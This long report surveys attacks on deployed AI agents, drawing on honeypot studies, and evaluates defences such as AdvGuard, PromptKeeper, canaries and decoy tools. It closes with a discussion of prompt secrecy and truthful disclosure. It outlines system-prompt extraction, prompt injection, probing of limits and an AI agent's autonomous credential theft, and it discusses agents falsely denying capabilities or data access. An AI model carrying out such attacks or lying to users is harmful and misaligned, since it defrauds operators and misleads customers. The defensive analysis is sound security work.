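Lenhard's decoys weren't MCP servers either, but nearly one in five of the addresses that contacted them checked for MCP. The article's table lists 2,161 such addresses. Its text gives 2,161 as the number of requests, which must be a mistake, because the table puts those requests at 1.4% of the total, or about 6,000 requests.

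Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks that exploited MCP features, which GreyNoise's study does not. Wiz, a cloud-security company, ran decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, Ollama and other products. LiteLLM passes an organisation's requests to many companies' models and can also connect those models to MCP servers. Attackers used one flaw in LiteLLM's MCP features to get in without a valid login, and another to run commands that installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

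The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Wiz published more than six months after GreyNoise and imitated a popular product with known flaws, while GreyNoise imitated plain MCP servers. GreyNoise had also said that the danger came from faulty software rather than from attackers targeting MCP itself, which fits what Wiz later saw. But Wiz doesn't report how many decoys it ran or how many attacks it recorded, so its study can't show how common these attacks are.

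The best indication of how many searchers go on to attack is in *AI-Native security platform*, a summary on the threat-intelligence site OffSeq. Unnamed researchers ran an open MCP decoy from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, and 596 of them used MCP to communicate with it. Of those 596, 24 (about 4%) exploited it. The rest may have been harmless or collecting addresses for later use, but the decoy couldn't record which.

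Amazon's network recorded one such attack in detail on a decoy MCP server, whose fake tools seemed to fetch cloud credentials and run commands. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker asked for the tool list and picked the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a typing error. Amazon attributes the attack to an AI agent working almost alone. A simple script may have made so quick a choice of tool, but the attacker also tried five ways of moving the test data, changing method whenever one failed, which does look like an agent. This is the clearest public case of an attacker using a tool list to choose what to attack, but it is a single case, and the server's designers had put a tempting tool in the list.

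### Who the visitors were

GreyNoise judged that the campaign with 62 addresses was probably the work of security researchers or bug hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws, because its methods are standard in that work. But it suspected them of going beyond accepted practice, because the campaign ran 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. It attributed the campaign with two addresses to a professional attacker drawing up a list of targets, since both addresses had long records of being used to exploit known flaws. Those records are reasonable evidence, but a hosting company can rent the same address to a new customer.

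Cohen and Fogel offer a more specific explanation for one of the two addresses, which they tie to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at a discount of 40% to 60%, without the providers' permission. On this account, the greetings and trivia questions checked the quality of the stolen access. Cohen and Fogel don't mention the other address, so the claim that one group ran both still rests on GreyNoise's judgement. Cohen and Fogel's decoy recorded 35,000 sessions in December and January, but some came from a machine that GreyNoise had also counted, so adding the two totals would count the same actor twice.

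Zenity Labs leans towards the view that the requests came from a malicious campaign, partly because there were so many and partly because security services had already flagged nine of the ten addresses that sent the most. Neither is strong evidence, because a large research scan also sends many requests, and security services are likely to flag any machine that scans heavily.

Researchers can learn more about intent by planting something that only a thief would use. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes stocking decoy systems with fake Amazon credentials that raised an alert whenever anyone tried them. Six machines took 53 sets over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried to use the credentials to run the cheapest model on Amazon's AI service, which no researcher or search index has a good reason to do. The machines followed the same routine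 each time, so hrbrmstr attributes all six to one operator. In each run they also used between 43 and 473 false labels, many of them the names of well-known AI crawlers, so counting labels would have overstated the number of operators even more than counting addresses.

Planted credentials reveal only certain intentions, though. They would catch someone who wants free use of a model, but not someone who wants to know the kitchenware shop's refund rules, because that person takes nothing that could raise an alert.

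### Hostile questions to deployed agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns servers and endpoints, not conversations with agents. The kitchenware shop rents its model and runs no Ollama server, so most of these visitors would have found nothing they wanted there. The order company's MCP server is a more likely target.

Even when visitors could talk to a model, few tried to learn its instructions. In Lenhard's study, jailbreaks and attempts to extract a prompt came from only 32 of the 11,312 addresses. One visitor supplied a system prompt containing a made-up key and then asked for the key back, which tests the model but reveals nothing about its owner. Elzer and colleagues recorded 4,148 prompts (1.4% of all requests) about the model or the system behind it, of which only 72 were distinct. Some were attempts to get system prompts or credentials, but the researchers don't count these separately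 from questions about which model was running. Another 138 prompts were attempts to retrieve earlier messages.

The Clawdbot decoy, which imitated part of a real agent, received some prompt injections, but Fogel and Cohen report that the more sophisticated attackers "skipped the AI entirely" and sent commands straight to the gateway. Those attackers requested lists of agents, sessions and connected devices before trying to read the configuration. They were doing reconnaissance against an agent without needing to persuade a model to describe itself.

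Wiz reports prompt injections meant to make agents run commands. It didn't capture the text of the prompts, so it published a reconstruction based on what the machines did afterwards. On a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents, Sekoia saw an attacker who wanted the agent's help more than information about it. After stealing credentials, the attacker tried to use the agent as an assistant for attacking other targets.

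The closest public evidence of hostile questioning is the *Q4 2025 Agent Security Trends Report* from Lakera, which sells filters for AI applications. The report covers 30 days in late 2025. Attackers' most common goal was to extract the system prompt, and a "meaningful share" of attempts seemed designed to study what the model would refuse. This kind of probing could reveal a £100 limit. But Lakera gives no counts. The page that offers the report describes attack traffic on live applications, while Lakera's article about the findings says the data also came from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which players try to trick AI agents. Players attack because the game asks them to, and its challenges influence what they try to extract. Without separate figures for the two sources, nobody outside Lakera can tell how much of the probing was hostile.

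Part of the reason for this gap is probably practical. An empty server with an open port attracts scanners within hours, but a convincing decoy of a shop's support agent needs a shop that someone would want to defraud. Companies that run real agents have better evidence in their chat logs, and can also add decoys to the agents themselves. But the logs are full of customers' private messages, and companies rarely publish them. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that such probing is rare.

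## Detecting probing without treating every question as hostile

An attacker who questions an agent has to go through the operator's own chat window and servers, so the operator has evidence that no internet-wide honeypot can collect. But honest customers leave much the same traces. If the kitchenware shop flagged everyone who asked what its agent can do, most of its alerts would be about customers who just wanted help with a problem such as a cracked kettle.

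Signs of probing can appear in five places.

| Where | What it can catch | What it misses | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single question | Open requests for hidden instructions | Ordinary questions about tools and limits | The user's message |
| A sequence of questions | Repeated rewordings of one request | Short or slow attempts, and those spread over several accounts | All messages in order, tied to a session |
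| The agent's reply | Hidden text on its way out, whatever the question was | Paraphrases, and facts that the prober infers | The reply, the protected text and sometimes the model's word probabilities |
| Tool calls | Attempts to find a limit by trial, and signs of hijacking | Questions that the agent answers without using a tool | Tool names, values and results |
| Requests to the server | Scans, and use that stays just under a quota | Most of what happens in the chat | Server logs, which may belong to another company |

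None of the five reveals passive observation.

### Judging one question at a time

The simplest detectors are classifiers that score each message before the model receives it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested three open-source products on 11,000 attempts to extract a system prompt and 1,000 ordinary messages.

| Product | Attempts caught | Ordinary messages wrongly flagged |
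|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with the researchers' improvements | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |

Vigil's lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 1,000 ordinary messages, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The researchers also tuned some settings on the test messages, which makes the products look better. They kept only attempts that worked against GPT-3.5. About 2% of those worked against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current attacker would probably use different ones.

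The harmless messages in such tests are often too easy. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its usual test data wrongly flagged about a third of them. Shire and Kim then tried every possible threshold on the detectors they had trained, and none gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. They had chosen the prompts to provoke mistakes, so a third isn't an estimate for everyday traffic. But a customer asking the shop about a suspicious email might well write something similar.

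These classifiers look for attempts to override or extract instructions. Akamai's survey questions did neither, and a classifier strict enough to flag them would also flag a large share of honest customers. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* includes a preview alert for reconnaissance against agents, covering attempts to learn an agent's capabilities as well as its instructions. Microsoft rates the alert low severity, below a jailbreak attempt, and publishes no accuracy figures with it.

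### AdvGuard and the pattern across a session

Someone who gets a refusal will often try again in other words. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests detecting near-copies by counting how many characters changed between messages, but this can miss a thorough rewording, which changes most of the characters. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues describe in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, compares the messages' meanings instead. It processes each message in four steps before the message reaches the model.

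1. A classifier scores the message on its own from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier message in the session and links the two if their embeddings are close enough. The researchers set that threshold with 10,000 harmless queries, so that unrelated messages mostly stay unlinked.
3. Linked messages form groups. AdvGuard adds up the similarity of all the links in each group, and a statistical test for outliers picks out any group whose total is far above the rest.
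4. A second classifier examines the pattern of links in that group. If it labels the group hostile, AdvGuard refuses everything else in the session.

The last step is necessary because a customer who revises a complaint over many messages can also reach a high total. Suppose five messages have four links, each with a similarity of 0.8. The total is 3.2 whether each message rewords the one before it or the last four all reword the first. To separate these cases, AdvGuard turns each link into a point and joins two points when their links share a message. The points form a chain in the first case, while in the second all four are joined to one another. Neither pattern is hostile in itself. The classifier, a small graph neural network, has learned from labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany extraction.

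Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published attack methods with five collections of harmless text, including school maths problems, film reviews and general instructions. One query in ten was hostile. For comparison, they ran two products that judge each message separately.

| | Hostile queries caught | Harmless queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard | 91.14% to 100% | 0% to 3.40% |
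| LLM Guard | 71% to 96% | 0.7% to 7.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 35% to 97% | 3.4% to 12.5% |

In tests that drew harmless queries from three collections of longer conversations, AdvGuard caught every hostile query and wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of the harmless ones. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per query and about 99 milliseconds for the slowest 1%, delays that few customers would notice.

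The researchers also let two of the attack methods adapt to AdvGuard's refusals. These methods recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. This is the most convincing result, although the four models attacked were small and one was GPT-2.

The F1 scores in the main comparison are less dependable. On the maths problems, AdvGuard caught 99.95% of one method's queries and wrongly flagged 3.40% of the harmless ones. If one query in ten is hostile, those rates give an F1 score of about 87%, but the paper reports 98.11%. The other two products' scores don't match that ratio either, so the table above omits F1.

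AdvGuard doesn't cover attackers who divide their questions among several accounts or sessions, or instructions that reach the agent through documents or tools. It doesn't process the agent's replies, so it can't detect whether anything leaked. The researchers built it to protect system prompts and didn't test it on questions about tools or refund limits.

The third and fourth steps begin only once a group has 30 messages. Until then, the first classifier works alone. It caught at least 95% of hostile queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another. The researchers attribute the lower figure to attacks that spread their purpose over many messages. A fraudster who only wants to know whether a refund needs a photograph would finish long before the thirtieth message. The tests also probably show little about how AdvGuard would treat a customer who argues about one refund for an hour, because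 the longer conversations in them averaged between 4 and 12 turns.

### Why most alerts can be false

When hostile queries are rare, most alerts can be false even at a false-positive rate of 3.4%, as most matches were false for the observer of network traffic.

AdvGuard's rates count queries, not sessions. Suppose the shop's agent receives 100,000 queries in a month and 100 of them are hostile. (That share is invented, since companies rarely publish one.) Suppose too that the detector catches all 100 and wrongly flags 3.4% of the rest:

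99,900 × 0.034 ≈ 3,397 false alarms

100 / (100 + 3,397) ≈ 0.029

Fewer than 3% of the alerts are real. If 10,000 of the 100,000 queries were hostile, as in the AdvGuard tests, the same detector would raise 3,060 false alarms, and about 77% of its alerts would be real.

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly the share of queries that are hostile, for even half of the shop's alerts to be real. AdvGuard wrongly flagged none of the film reviews but did far worse than 0.1% on the maths problems, so an operator has to measure the rate on its own customers' messages before relying on any published figure. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes a similar argument about detectors that screen everything an agent's tools return, and measures how many attacks they catch when they may flag 1% of harmless material. Even at 1%, the shop would get about 999 false alarms for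 its 100 real ones.

False alarms could affect a larger share of sessions than of queries, because AdvGuard may refuse the rest of a session after one wrong decision. If the shop's customers send ten queries each, the 100,000 queries make up 10,000 sessions. The 3,397 false alarms would affect about 340 sessions (3.4%) if they were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, and 3,397 sessions (34%) if each fell in a different one. The paper's figures aren't enough to narrow this range.

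Detectors that examine an agent's tool calls have the same problem, and here the published figures are counted by session. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None varied that share. The researchers then tested a detector that ranks a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. With 2% of sessions hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

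An operator can improve these odds by checking fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns faked voices and video, recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases. It also points out that more false alarms can be acceptable when they lead to a callback before a large transfer than when they block routine calls. By the same reasoning, the shop could look closely at sessions that end in a refund request and leave questions about opening hours alone.

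### Checking the reply

A filter on the agent's output can keep hidden text from leaking even if nobody recognises the question as hostile. El Yadini recommended one after the Quarkslab test for this reason. The simplest kind searches each reply for passages from the system prompt. In the AdvGuard experiments, such a filter cut the share of attacks that recovered the prompt as a continuous passage from 74–98% to 9–33%. The remaining leaks show that the filter can miss a translated or reworded prompt, because it no longer matches the original.

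*PromptKeeper* uses token probabilities, rather than matching words, to check whether a reply draws on the system prompt. A model assigns a probability to every token it produces, and a reply that draws on the system prompt tends to be more probable when the prompt is present. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the reply. It then compares the average with two sets of replies the operator collected in advance, one produced with the prompt and one without, to see which set the new reply fits better.

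In tests on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, PromptKeeper kept what attackers recovered close to what they could have guessed if the model had no system prompt. On the 8-billion model, the similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt fell from 91.0 to 73.1 on a scale with a maximum of 100, while attackers facing a model without a system prompt scored 73.2. PromptKeeper was somewhat less effective against ordinary questions about what the assistant does, where similarity fell from 90.9 to 85.0. Its 5% setting controls how many leaks the test lets through, not the false-positive rate.

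The shop probably couldn't use this method, because companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal the full probabilities. It could still run a plain text search on replies and remove tool calls and other internal records. Neither kind of filter can stop a customer from learning a rule the agent has to apply. If the agent approves a refund without asking for a photograph, the customer knows it didn't need one.

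### Watching tool calls and servers

Tool calls show what the agent tried to do. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and suggests that operators treat failed calls as a possible early sign of an attack. Suppose the payment server rejects refunds of £140, £120 and £105 for the same account within ten minutes. Someone may be looking for the refund limit, or a customer may have received broken plates. Either way, the three rejections give staff a better reason to investigate than a question about the returns policy would.

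A detector needs a lot of access to use such signs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found that records without the contents of the calls were not enough. Its detector uses tool names, the values the model filled in and the tools' responses, so it also processes customers' personal data. It classifies a session only after it has ended, which helps an investigator but is too late to stop a refund made during the session.

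These detectors also adapt badly to change. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools that their detectors had learned from. Once fewer than about half of the calls used a familiar tool, the detectors that had ranked best became the worst. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. A shop whose order company keeps adding tools would have to retrain and retest its detector each time. The detectors would also miss someone who only asks questions that the agent can answer from its context, because those questions produce no tool calls.

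*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests monitoring servers for callers whose use repeatedly approaches a quota without exceeding it. This could reveal a program that has learned where the limit is and is staying below it. A busy shop that has paid for a fixed number of calls would show the same pattern, and because the paper's example is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often such false alarms would occur.

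Microsoft's alerts cover changes in callers' network addresses, software labels and login methods, and Microsoft warns that valid requests can trigger them. It rates any access through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, as high severity, though it acknowledges that Tor has legitimate uses. A customer who uses Tor for privacy would therefore trigger a more serious alert than someone who methodically asks the agent about its instructions.

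### Decoys inside an agent

An operator can also put a random string of characters, often called a canary, in the system prompt. If the string appears in a reply, the model has copied at least part of the prompt. This check takes almost no effort to set up, and it should rarely cause false alarms because honest users have no reason to try to extract the string.

A marked string can reveal a leak only if the model copies it along with the instructions. Gakh and Bahsi found that, with default settings, Vigil's strings caught none of the leaks and Rebuff's caught at most 1%, depending on the type of attack. The model repeated its instructions but left the string out, apparently because it didn't treat the string as part of them. When the researchers added a line to Rebuff's prompt explaining what the string was and when to include it, detection rose to between 41% and 94%. That result comes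 from GPT-3.5, and an operator would have to repeat the test on its own model. The string also can't reveal a leak that paraphrases the rules.

An operator can also add a decoy tool to the agent's tool list, which does nothing except raise an alarm when the model calls it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a version with tools named after administrative functions, and states that an alarm is correct 100% of the time because no harmless request leads to such a tool. That figure comes from reasoning about the design, not from measurement. Yin and colleagues found that models sometimes call tools unrelated to the task, so a model could set off the alarm without anyone probing it.

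*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports the best test so far. They gave agents three decoy tools and five fake credentials, and checked that payments and messages went only to approved destinations. None of these defenses raised a false alarm in 485 runs of ordinary tasks. The runs were 97 tasks repeated five times on one model, GPT-4o-mini, so they are weaker evidence than 485 different tasks would be.

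The same defences caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed, but the decoys contributed little. The check on destinations raised 120 alarms on that model, while the decoy tools raised 15. On Llama 3.3 the decoy tools raised none. The fake credentials caught attacks aimed specifically at credentials, but they caught nothing in the standard tests because those agents never read the files where credentials would be. Rassul and Rashid also report that the system caught all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, which is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, where no attack on that model succeeded even without a defence.

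AgentShield addresses agents that follow instructions hidden in their data, and it hasn't been shown to detect users who probe. If a user asks what tools the agent has, the agent may include the decoys in its list, and this won't trigger an alert because the model hasn't called anything. The decoys' names can also reveal their purpose. One of AgentShield's decoys is explicitly named as a tool for sending data to an attacker's server, because the model might call a decoy with a subtler name during legitimate work. The kitchenware shop's agent might also tell an ordinary customer that it can export everyone's data. The shop could instruct the agent not to mention the decoys, but models don't always follow such instructions.

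It is also unclear how much decoys add to other protections. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies have compared a system with decoys to an equally hardened one without them.

### What to do about a suspicious session

An operator that suspects probing can respond in several ways. The entries below are inferences from how each response works, because these studies didn't measure how the responses burden real customers.

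| Response | Cost to an honest customer | What a prober may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session for review | None they would notice, though the shop keeps more of their messages | Nothing |
| Slow the replies | A longer wait | That something triggered the delay, if it always begins at the same point |
| Require a login | An extra step, which some people won't take | That the shop treats the next answer as sensitive |
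| Narrow the answers | Less help, and perhaps a misleading reply | Little, if the replies still look normal |
| Block the message or session | No help at all | That the message crossed a line, and sometimes which one |

Logging is the only one of these that an operator can safely apply to every alert when 97% of the alerts are false. But reading the logged sessions for all 3,497 of the shop's alerts, at two minutes each, would take about 117 hours a month. The shop could reasonably have staff read only the sessions that also contain a rejected refund or some other concrete sign of probing.

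A login requirement makes it harder to start over in another session, which would help a detector like AdvGuard detect the whole pattern. It does less against a fraudster willing to open several accounts. The shop can limit the inconvenience by letting anyone ask general questions and requiring a login only for orders and refunds, where it has to identify the customer anyway.

Blocking a reply can reveal the hidden instructions as well as lose a customer. If a filter blocks replies only when they resemble those instructions, each block confirms that the reply was close to the truth. *PromptKeeper* demonstrates this with an assistant for drafting emails whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. A version that withheld leaking replies gave no answer when a reply contained a number near 100 and answered normally otherwise, which revealed the limit. A filter guarding the shop's £100 limit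 could reveal it in the same way.

To remedy a suspected leak, PromptKeeper generates a new reply using a dummy system prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. The prober gets an ordinary-looking answer and can't tell that the filter intervened. This is better than silence for an honest customer, but without the shop's instructions, the agent might give general advice about returns that doesn't match the shop's policy.

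AdvGuard shows the same short refusal each time it blocks. The adaptive attacks in its tests received those refusals and still recovered very little, so a visible block doesn't always help an attacker much. AdvGuard's refusals depend on how the questions relate to one another, not on whether a guess is correct, so they don't confirm a secret the way PromptKeeper's example did.

For most alerts, the shop would do best to let the agent keep answering but restrict what it can do. If a session looks suspicious, the software can send any refund to a member of staff for approval without changing the rest of the conversation. A customer flagged by mistake then waits a little longer for a £38 refund, and a prober learns only that some refunds need approval, which the shop could state on its returns page.

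## Does openness about capabilities weaken security?

If the kitchenware shop states on its returns page that staff approve some refunds, a fraudster can learn this without probing the agent. Reading the page also leaves nothing suspicious in the logs, because anyone might read it. This is a real argument for saying less, but it is weaker than it first looks, mainly because much of what operators withhold gets out anyway, or wouldn't help an attacker much if the surrounding software worked properly.

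### The argument for secrecy

The argument needs four premises:

1. Disclosing what an agent can do, and how it decides, makes reconnaissance cheaper.
2. Cheaper reconnaissance makes attacks succeed more often.
3. Withholding the information really keeps it from attackers.
4. Users, other agents and overseers lose less from secrecy than the operator gains.

All four conditions have to hold for the same piece of information, and it is easy to pick an example that meets them, such as a password kept outside the model's context. The fact that a shop's support agent can arrange refunds probably meets only the first.

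### What cheaper reconnaissance is worth

Disclosure nearly always makes reconnaissance easier, but often only slightly. A fraudster interested in one shop saves a message or two, while someone choosing among thousands of agents saves much more.

How much the saving matters depends on the attacker's other costs. The expected profit from attacking one target is roughly

profit = p × V − r − a

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth, r is the cost of reconnaissance and a is the cost of the attack itself. Suppose that r and a are 50p each. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the shop's £100 limit exists only in the prompt, one successful injection might be worth £2,000. With a 5% chance of success, the expected profit is £99. Publishing everything removes r and raises the profit to £99.50, which won't change anyone's mind. If the published details also raise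 the chance of success to 7%, the profit becomes £139.50.

Now suppose that software checks every refund against a real order, so each attempt has a 1% chance of gaining £40. The attacker loses 60p per attempt on average, or 10p if disclosure makes reconnaissance free. If disclosure also raises the chance of success to 1.4%, the attacker makes 6p. Disclosure can make a marginal attack profitable, but in this example enforcement makes a far bigger difference than secrecy.

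The argument depends mostly on how much knowledge raises p, and the evidence for that is thin. The experiment by Li and colleagues with recovered prompts suggested that knowledge helps somewhat. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly map an agent's logic, tools and limits before they strike. But the article is on the website of Akamai, which sells a product to detect such mapping, and public decoys have recorded little of it. It is still plausible that knowledge raises p, because an attacker who knows what a tool needs can at least avoid requests that are bound to fail.

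### Whether withholding works

The survey by Yang and colleagues showed that operators often fail to keep system prompts secret. According to OWASP, attackers don't need the prompt's wording, because they can almost certainly work out many of an application's guardrails by using it and watching the results.

Developers have had the same trouble with text that isn't in the prompt. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long, unpublished document about its values that Anthropic had used in training. The programmer Simon Willison describes the episode in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic soon confirmed the document was real and released the full version in January 2026. It is more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt.

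Secrecy can help even if it isn't perfect. The assistant that Quarkslab tested kept its system prompt secret through more than 200 attempts, and an attacker who has to try that many times gives the operator many chances to notice. That is a good reason not to disclose everything. But it helps only if someone is watching, and with the false-positive rates in the AdvGuard tests, most of the shop's alerts would be about honest customers. Publishing ordinary facts about the agent might make detection easier, because customers who can read what it does have less reason to ask it.

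Withholding works much better for information that never enters the model's context. If the payment server calculates a fraud score and returns only "approved" or "sent to staff", the model has no score to repeat.

### What secrecy costs other people

A customer who doesn't know what an agent can do wastes time on requests it can't carry out, and may never ask for things it can do. A shopping agent acting for a customer may go to another shop. These losses are small for each person, but they affect everyone who uses the agent, and only a few users are attackers.

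When companies keep system prompts secret, overseers lose a way to check what the companies say about them. In May 2025, after an incident involving its Grok chatbot, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. When Grok produced antisemitic replies that July, xAI blamed a system prompt and quoted some of its text. Willison reported that the quoted text didn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. The most likely explanation may be a clerical error, since xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. But outsiders could make this comparison only because xAI had published its prompts.

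Operators can answer that overseers should get private access instead. That works for an appointed auditor, but it excludes people who notice problems nobody asked them to look for. This matters more for Grok, whose prompt thousands of people will read, than for the kitchenware shop. The shop gives up little by showing its prompt only to an auditor, because hardly anyone else would read it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

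In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design. Another was that its users should be able to change the key whenever they like. These requirements belong together because an army gives the same equipment to thousands of people, and the enemy eventually captures some of it. If only the key was secret, the army can change the key, but if the cipher depended on a secret design, the army has to replace all the equipment.

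An operator can follow the principle by assuming that attackers know its system prompt, and still keep the prompt private.

The kitchenware shop can apply this to the program that checks refunds. An attacker who reads the program's code learns that it rejects refunds above £100, but still can't get a larger one approved. The shop needs to keep secret only the credential for the payment server, which it can replace in minutes.

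Kerckhoffs's principle fits system prompts badly. Suppose the prompt includes an instruction to refuse a refund if the customer's description of the damage keeps changing. That instruction is part of the defence, because only the model can judge whether a description has changed, and an attacker who knows the instruction can prepare for it. Someone might conclude that the principle doesn't apply to language models yet, and that secrecy is a reasonable stopgap, because nobody knows how to build a model that reliably follows its instructions against an attacker who has read them.

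The point about models is fair, but secrecy is a poor stopgap because models so often repeat their prompts. The shop also can't recover from a leak by rewording the prompt, as an army would by replacing a lost key, because the new prompt can leak in the same way. It would do better to design the agent as if every attacker had the prompt, and to limit what a misled model can do.

A numerical limit is more like a key, since the shop can change it quickly, but it is far easier to guess. A limit in whole pounds below £1,000 has only 999 possible values, and each rejected refund rules out every limit at or above that amount. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them.

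### OWASP's position on leaked prompts

OWASP takes a similar position without mentioning Kerckhoffs. Its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, LLM07, lists four kinds of content that can cause trouble if leaked: sensitive functionality such as keys or the type of database in use, internal rules, filtering criteria, and permissions and user roles. In each case, OWASP considers the real risk to be the underlying weakness rather than the disclosure.

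OWASP therefore recommends keeping secrets and access checks away from the model and having an independent system inspect its output. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the privileges its task requires. The kitchenware shop could have one agent that looks up orders and another that issues refunds, so a customer who misled the first would get no money.

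OWASP doesn't treat leaks as harmless, though, and its page is not entirely consistent. It advises against treating the prompt as a secret, then describes some internal rules as information that "should be kept confidential". In one of its two attack scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids running code, uses prompt injection to get around the prohibition, and runs code on the system. Reading the prompt helped, but the attack also needed software that let the model run code despite the prohibition. OWASP's position is roughly that operators should avoid leaks where they can and make sure that nothing important depends on avoiding them.

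The broader entry on the 2026 list, hidden context exposure, ranks eighth. According to SecureFlag, a company that trains developers in security, exposure matters when it reveals details that "materially increase attacker capability". It also says developers should assume that attackers can discover the hidden context. Asking whether a detail would materially help an attacker is more useful than asking whether a text is confidential, because an operator can apply the question line by line. An unenforced £100 limit in the shop's prompt would clearly help an attacker, while the sentence about a friendly tone would not.

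### What AI developers publish

The companies that build the leading models have made different choices about their own prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared those choices in July 2025.

| Developer | System prompts for its own services, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public, but without the descriptions of some tools |
| xAI | Public, with a promise of regular updates |
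| OpenAI | Private |
| Google DeepMind | Private |
| Meta, DeepSeek | Private, though anyone who runs their downloadable models chooses the prompt |

Anthropic's disclosure omits tool descriptions, a significant gap because they affect what the model does at least as much as advice about tone. They are also the part an attacker would most like to read, so Anthropic may have left them out partly for security. xAI says it does not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

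On its page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, the University of California, San Francisco, gives concerns about security and misuse as reasons OpenAI keeps its system instructions private. This is the university's explanation, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and reports that public feedback has led to many changes. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in full and lets anyone reuse it. In it, Anthropic also promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

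Neither document describes a particular agent. The Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow it. Someone who has read both closely still wouldn't know the kitchenware agent's refund limit or whether anything enforces it.

### Declining to answer and denying a capability

An agent can hide a tool by declining to discuss it or by falsely saying "I have no such tool." Both answers can look equally secure to an operator because neither reveals the tool, but the false denial misleads users. A customer who gets a refusal knows there is something to ask staff about, while one who gets a false denial has no reason to ask.

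The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mostly follows this distinction. It generally allows an assistant to tell users about its identity, capabilities and available tools, but treats the text of the system prompt as private by default. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who uses what they learned from a training manual to answer customers' questions but doesn't hand over the manual.

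One of OpenAI's examples resembles the kitchenware agent. A company tells its assistant not to give refunds, which shop staff must approve, and to use sympathetic language when explaining this. The company lets the assistant share the first instruction but not the second. The assistant should decline if a user demands the whole message, but if the user asks whether it can give refunds, it should answer truthfully that it can't and that staff have to approve them.

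In another example, the hidden instructions ban a certain word and a user asks whether they mention it. The assistant should refuse to answer, even though a false "no" would protect the secret better. Refusing protects the secret only if the assistant also refuses when the word isn't in its instructions. If it answered "no" whenever that was true, a refusal would reveal that the word was there. An operator who wants the agent to decline questions about fraud checks should therefore have it decline all of them in the same way, including those with harmless answers. This keeps some harmless answers from honest customers, which is a good reason to keep the list of such subjects short.

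OpenAI also asks the assistant not to apply its instructions silently if that would mislead the user, unless the instructions are explicitly confidential. For example, an assistant told to answer only in metric units should say it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres.

The document does allow a model to lie as a last resort, if this is strictly necessary to protect information that its instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or if the user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick the model into revealing its instructions. OpenAI allows this because some questions are designed so that even a refusal reveals the answer. That can happen, but a model is poorly placed to recognise bad faith, for the same reason that the shop can't tell a fraudster's question from a customer's. Authorised testers also behave like people acting in bad faith, so they would be among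 those most likely to get a false answer.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Model Spec, on 18 August 2026, added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### An agent that denies having customer data

If a customer asks the kitchenware agent whether it can see private data, it could easily say no, as some assistants in Akamai's survey did. That answer would be false, because each order record the agent looks up contains a name, an address and a list of purchases.

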